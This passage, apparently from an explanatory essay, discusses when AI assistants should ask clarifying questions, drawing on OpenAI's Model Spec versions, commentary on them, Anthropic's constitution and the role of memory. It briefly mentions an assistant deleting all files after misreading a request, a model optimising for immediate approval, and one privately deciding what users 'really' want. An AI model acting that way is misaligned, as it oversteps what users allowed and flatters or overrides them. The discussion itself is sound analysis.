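The same study shows why we can't rely only on what people say before anyone questions them. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then later accepted one ending in ".edu". They had probably overlooked universities when writing the rule rather than changed their mind. Asking about an example that contradicts the rule can reveal such an oversight without suggesting an answer. A developer can detect leading questions by varying the wording at random and checking whether the answers change. If 80% say yes to "A beach holiday, then?" but only 50% choose the beach when the question names both options, most of the difference comes from the wording.

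### Developers' written guidance on asking

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, lists one guideline from an early 2025 version as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and context alone can override them. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also covers actions. An assistant told to "clean up my desktop" might misunderstand and delete all the files, so it should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask where appropriate.

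Neither passage specifies how much a question burdens the user, and "when appropriate" could describe an assistant that asks constantly or one that hardly ever asks, so the training labels have to determine when asking is appropriate.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model following the new version should cover all the readings of an ambiguous question if it can. It should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives.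 For the medal request, covering all the readings means replying "121 medals, 46 of them gold", which was also the best reply in the earlier calculation.

The new text also addresses the difference between discovering a want and forming one. It warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is roughly what training on next-turn labels encourages, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, such as whether they will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Asking a clarifying question is one way to avoid this, provided the question doesn't lead the user to the predicted answer.

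Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is a constitution for its model, Claude. Mowshowitz writes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. A character-based approach presumably leaves the model to judge more often whether to ask or guess, which makes the labels that shape its judgement more important.

Models also don't necessarily follow written guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

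Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection in the October version on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions. A memory that a user typed "gold" last week could make it unnecessary to ask again. But if the assistant wrongly answered "121" last week and the user left without correcting it, a memory that this user wants medal totals would give the assistant a reason to repeat the mistake.
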